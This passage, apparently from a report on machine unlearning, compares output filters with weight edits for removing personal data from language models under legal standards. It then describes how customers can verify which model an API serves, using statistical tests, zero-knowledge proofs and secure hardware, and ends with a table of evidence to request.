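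Someone with access to a model's weights can rule out a filter or prompt that hides the knowledge, but this doesn't fully establish that the knowledge is gone. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues on removing Korean, two models had almost identical outputs, and only further training revealed that one had kept much more of the language.

### Is suppression enough behind an API?

Thaker and colleagues argue for accepting suppression when every user goes through an API. Such users see only outputs, and a filter can keep a fact out of them just as a weight edit can. They also have no retrained model to compare with. A strict comparison with a retrained model would reject most filters, since a refusal doesn't resemble that model's answer, and so could rule out a method that works well against realistic users.

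They add that weight edits don't yet deserve a higher status than prompts or filters, because fine-tuning often leaves recoverable knowledge and hadn't been conclusively shown to resist recovery better. In their view, neither approach had been shown to satisfy the law, though they accept that future legal definitions might require changing the weights.

The argument is strongest under the assumption that users are curious but don't try to trick the system. It also assumes that people can reach the model only through the API, which may not remain true. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer could publish them or build a new product without the old filter. The developer's own staff can already query the model directly.

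Changing a public model can reveal what was removed. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that API users may compare a model's answers before and after an update. If only the answers about one person have changed, they can infer who probably made a removal request. This can happen whether the developer edits the weights or adds a filter.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether holding the data is a problem in itself. A well-tested filter is enough for a business that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss a competitor, because the business isn't harmed by the model holding the data. The Munich court's reasoning treats the copy in the weights as an infringement, which a filter doesn't remove. The EDPB's test depends on how likely extraction is, but it includes direct access by the developer, so a filter alone is hard to defend.

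Most weight edits leave some information behind, so replacing the filter with an edit may not satisfy either standard. A developer that can't retrain immediately could edit the weights, keep a filter in front of them and exclude the data from its next model's training. The edit reduces what a thief or a careless product team could expose, and the filter catches questions that the edited model can still answer.

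### Which model is answering?

All these tests assume that the model being tested is the one people use, which a customer can't confirm. The API usually returns a model name, but the provider's software supplies it. The provider could change the weights, store them at lower precision, add a hidden instruction or send some questions to a different model, all under the same name. A removal that passed the tests could also disappear if the provider went back to an earlier version.

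Statistical tests can catch some substitutions. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from the Llama weights that Meta had published, and found that 11 of the services gave answers with a different distribution. The weights of a closed model aren't public, so a customer can only compare new answers with ones saved earlier. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the change affected the removal.

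Cryptography offers a stronger check. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that binds the provider to them without revealing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof that running the committed weights on the customer's prompt produces that answer. The customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights. If an auditor has tested the committed model, the customer knows that the same model is answering.

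The proof is slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that proving one inference run of a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later systems may be faster, but a similar delay would be unacceptable in a live chat, and the leading models are much larger.

A provider could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of answers. It would have to record each answer before learning whether the customer wanted a proof. Otherwise, it could use the right model only when checked. If it used the wrong model for 10% of answers, 30 random checks would catch it about 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

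Secure hardware is an alternative that requires less computation. A protected chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature. This adds little delay, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip's design.

Neither technique shows that the weights are free of the individual's data, because a provider can produce a valid proof for a model that still retains all of it. Proving removal would also require evidence about how the provider trained the model, such as a proof covering the training run or an auditor's inspection of the data and logs. The commitment has to cover any filter or router, or the provider could change those without affecting the proof.

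### Evidence to ask for

Anyone checking a removal should first get a written statement of whether the training data, the weights, the prompt or a filter changed. The evidence worth asking for next depends on whether they have access to the model's weights.

| Access | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Full | Records of the search for the data and its near-copies; training logs; scores beside those of retrained models, or of invented people left out of training; confirmation that old checkpoints are gone |
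| Weights-only | Results with filters and adapters removed; fine-tuning on half the facts and testing on the rest; internal probes; a clean model or invented people as a control |
| Logit | Probability of the correct answer in several wordings and formats, beside the same scores for similar people; membership inference with comparison texts |
| Text-only | Hundreds of answers per important fact, across paraphrases and formats, with retained questions as a control; new tests after every model update; an outside auditor's report tied to a commitment or hardware signature, if the provider offers one |
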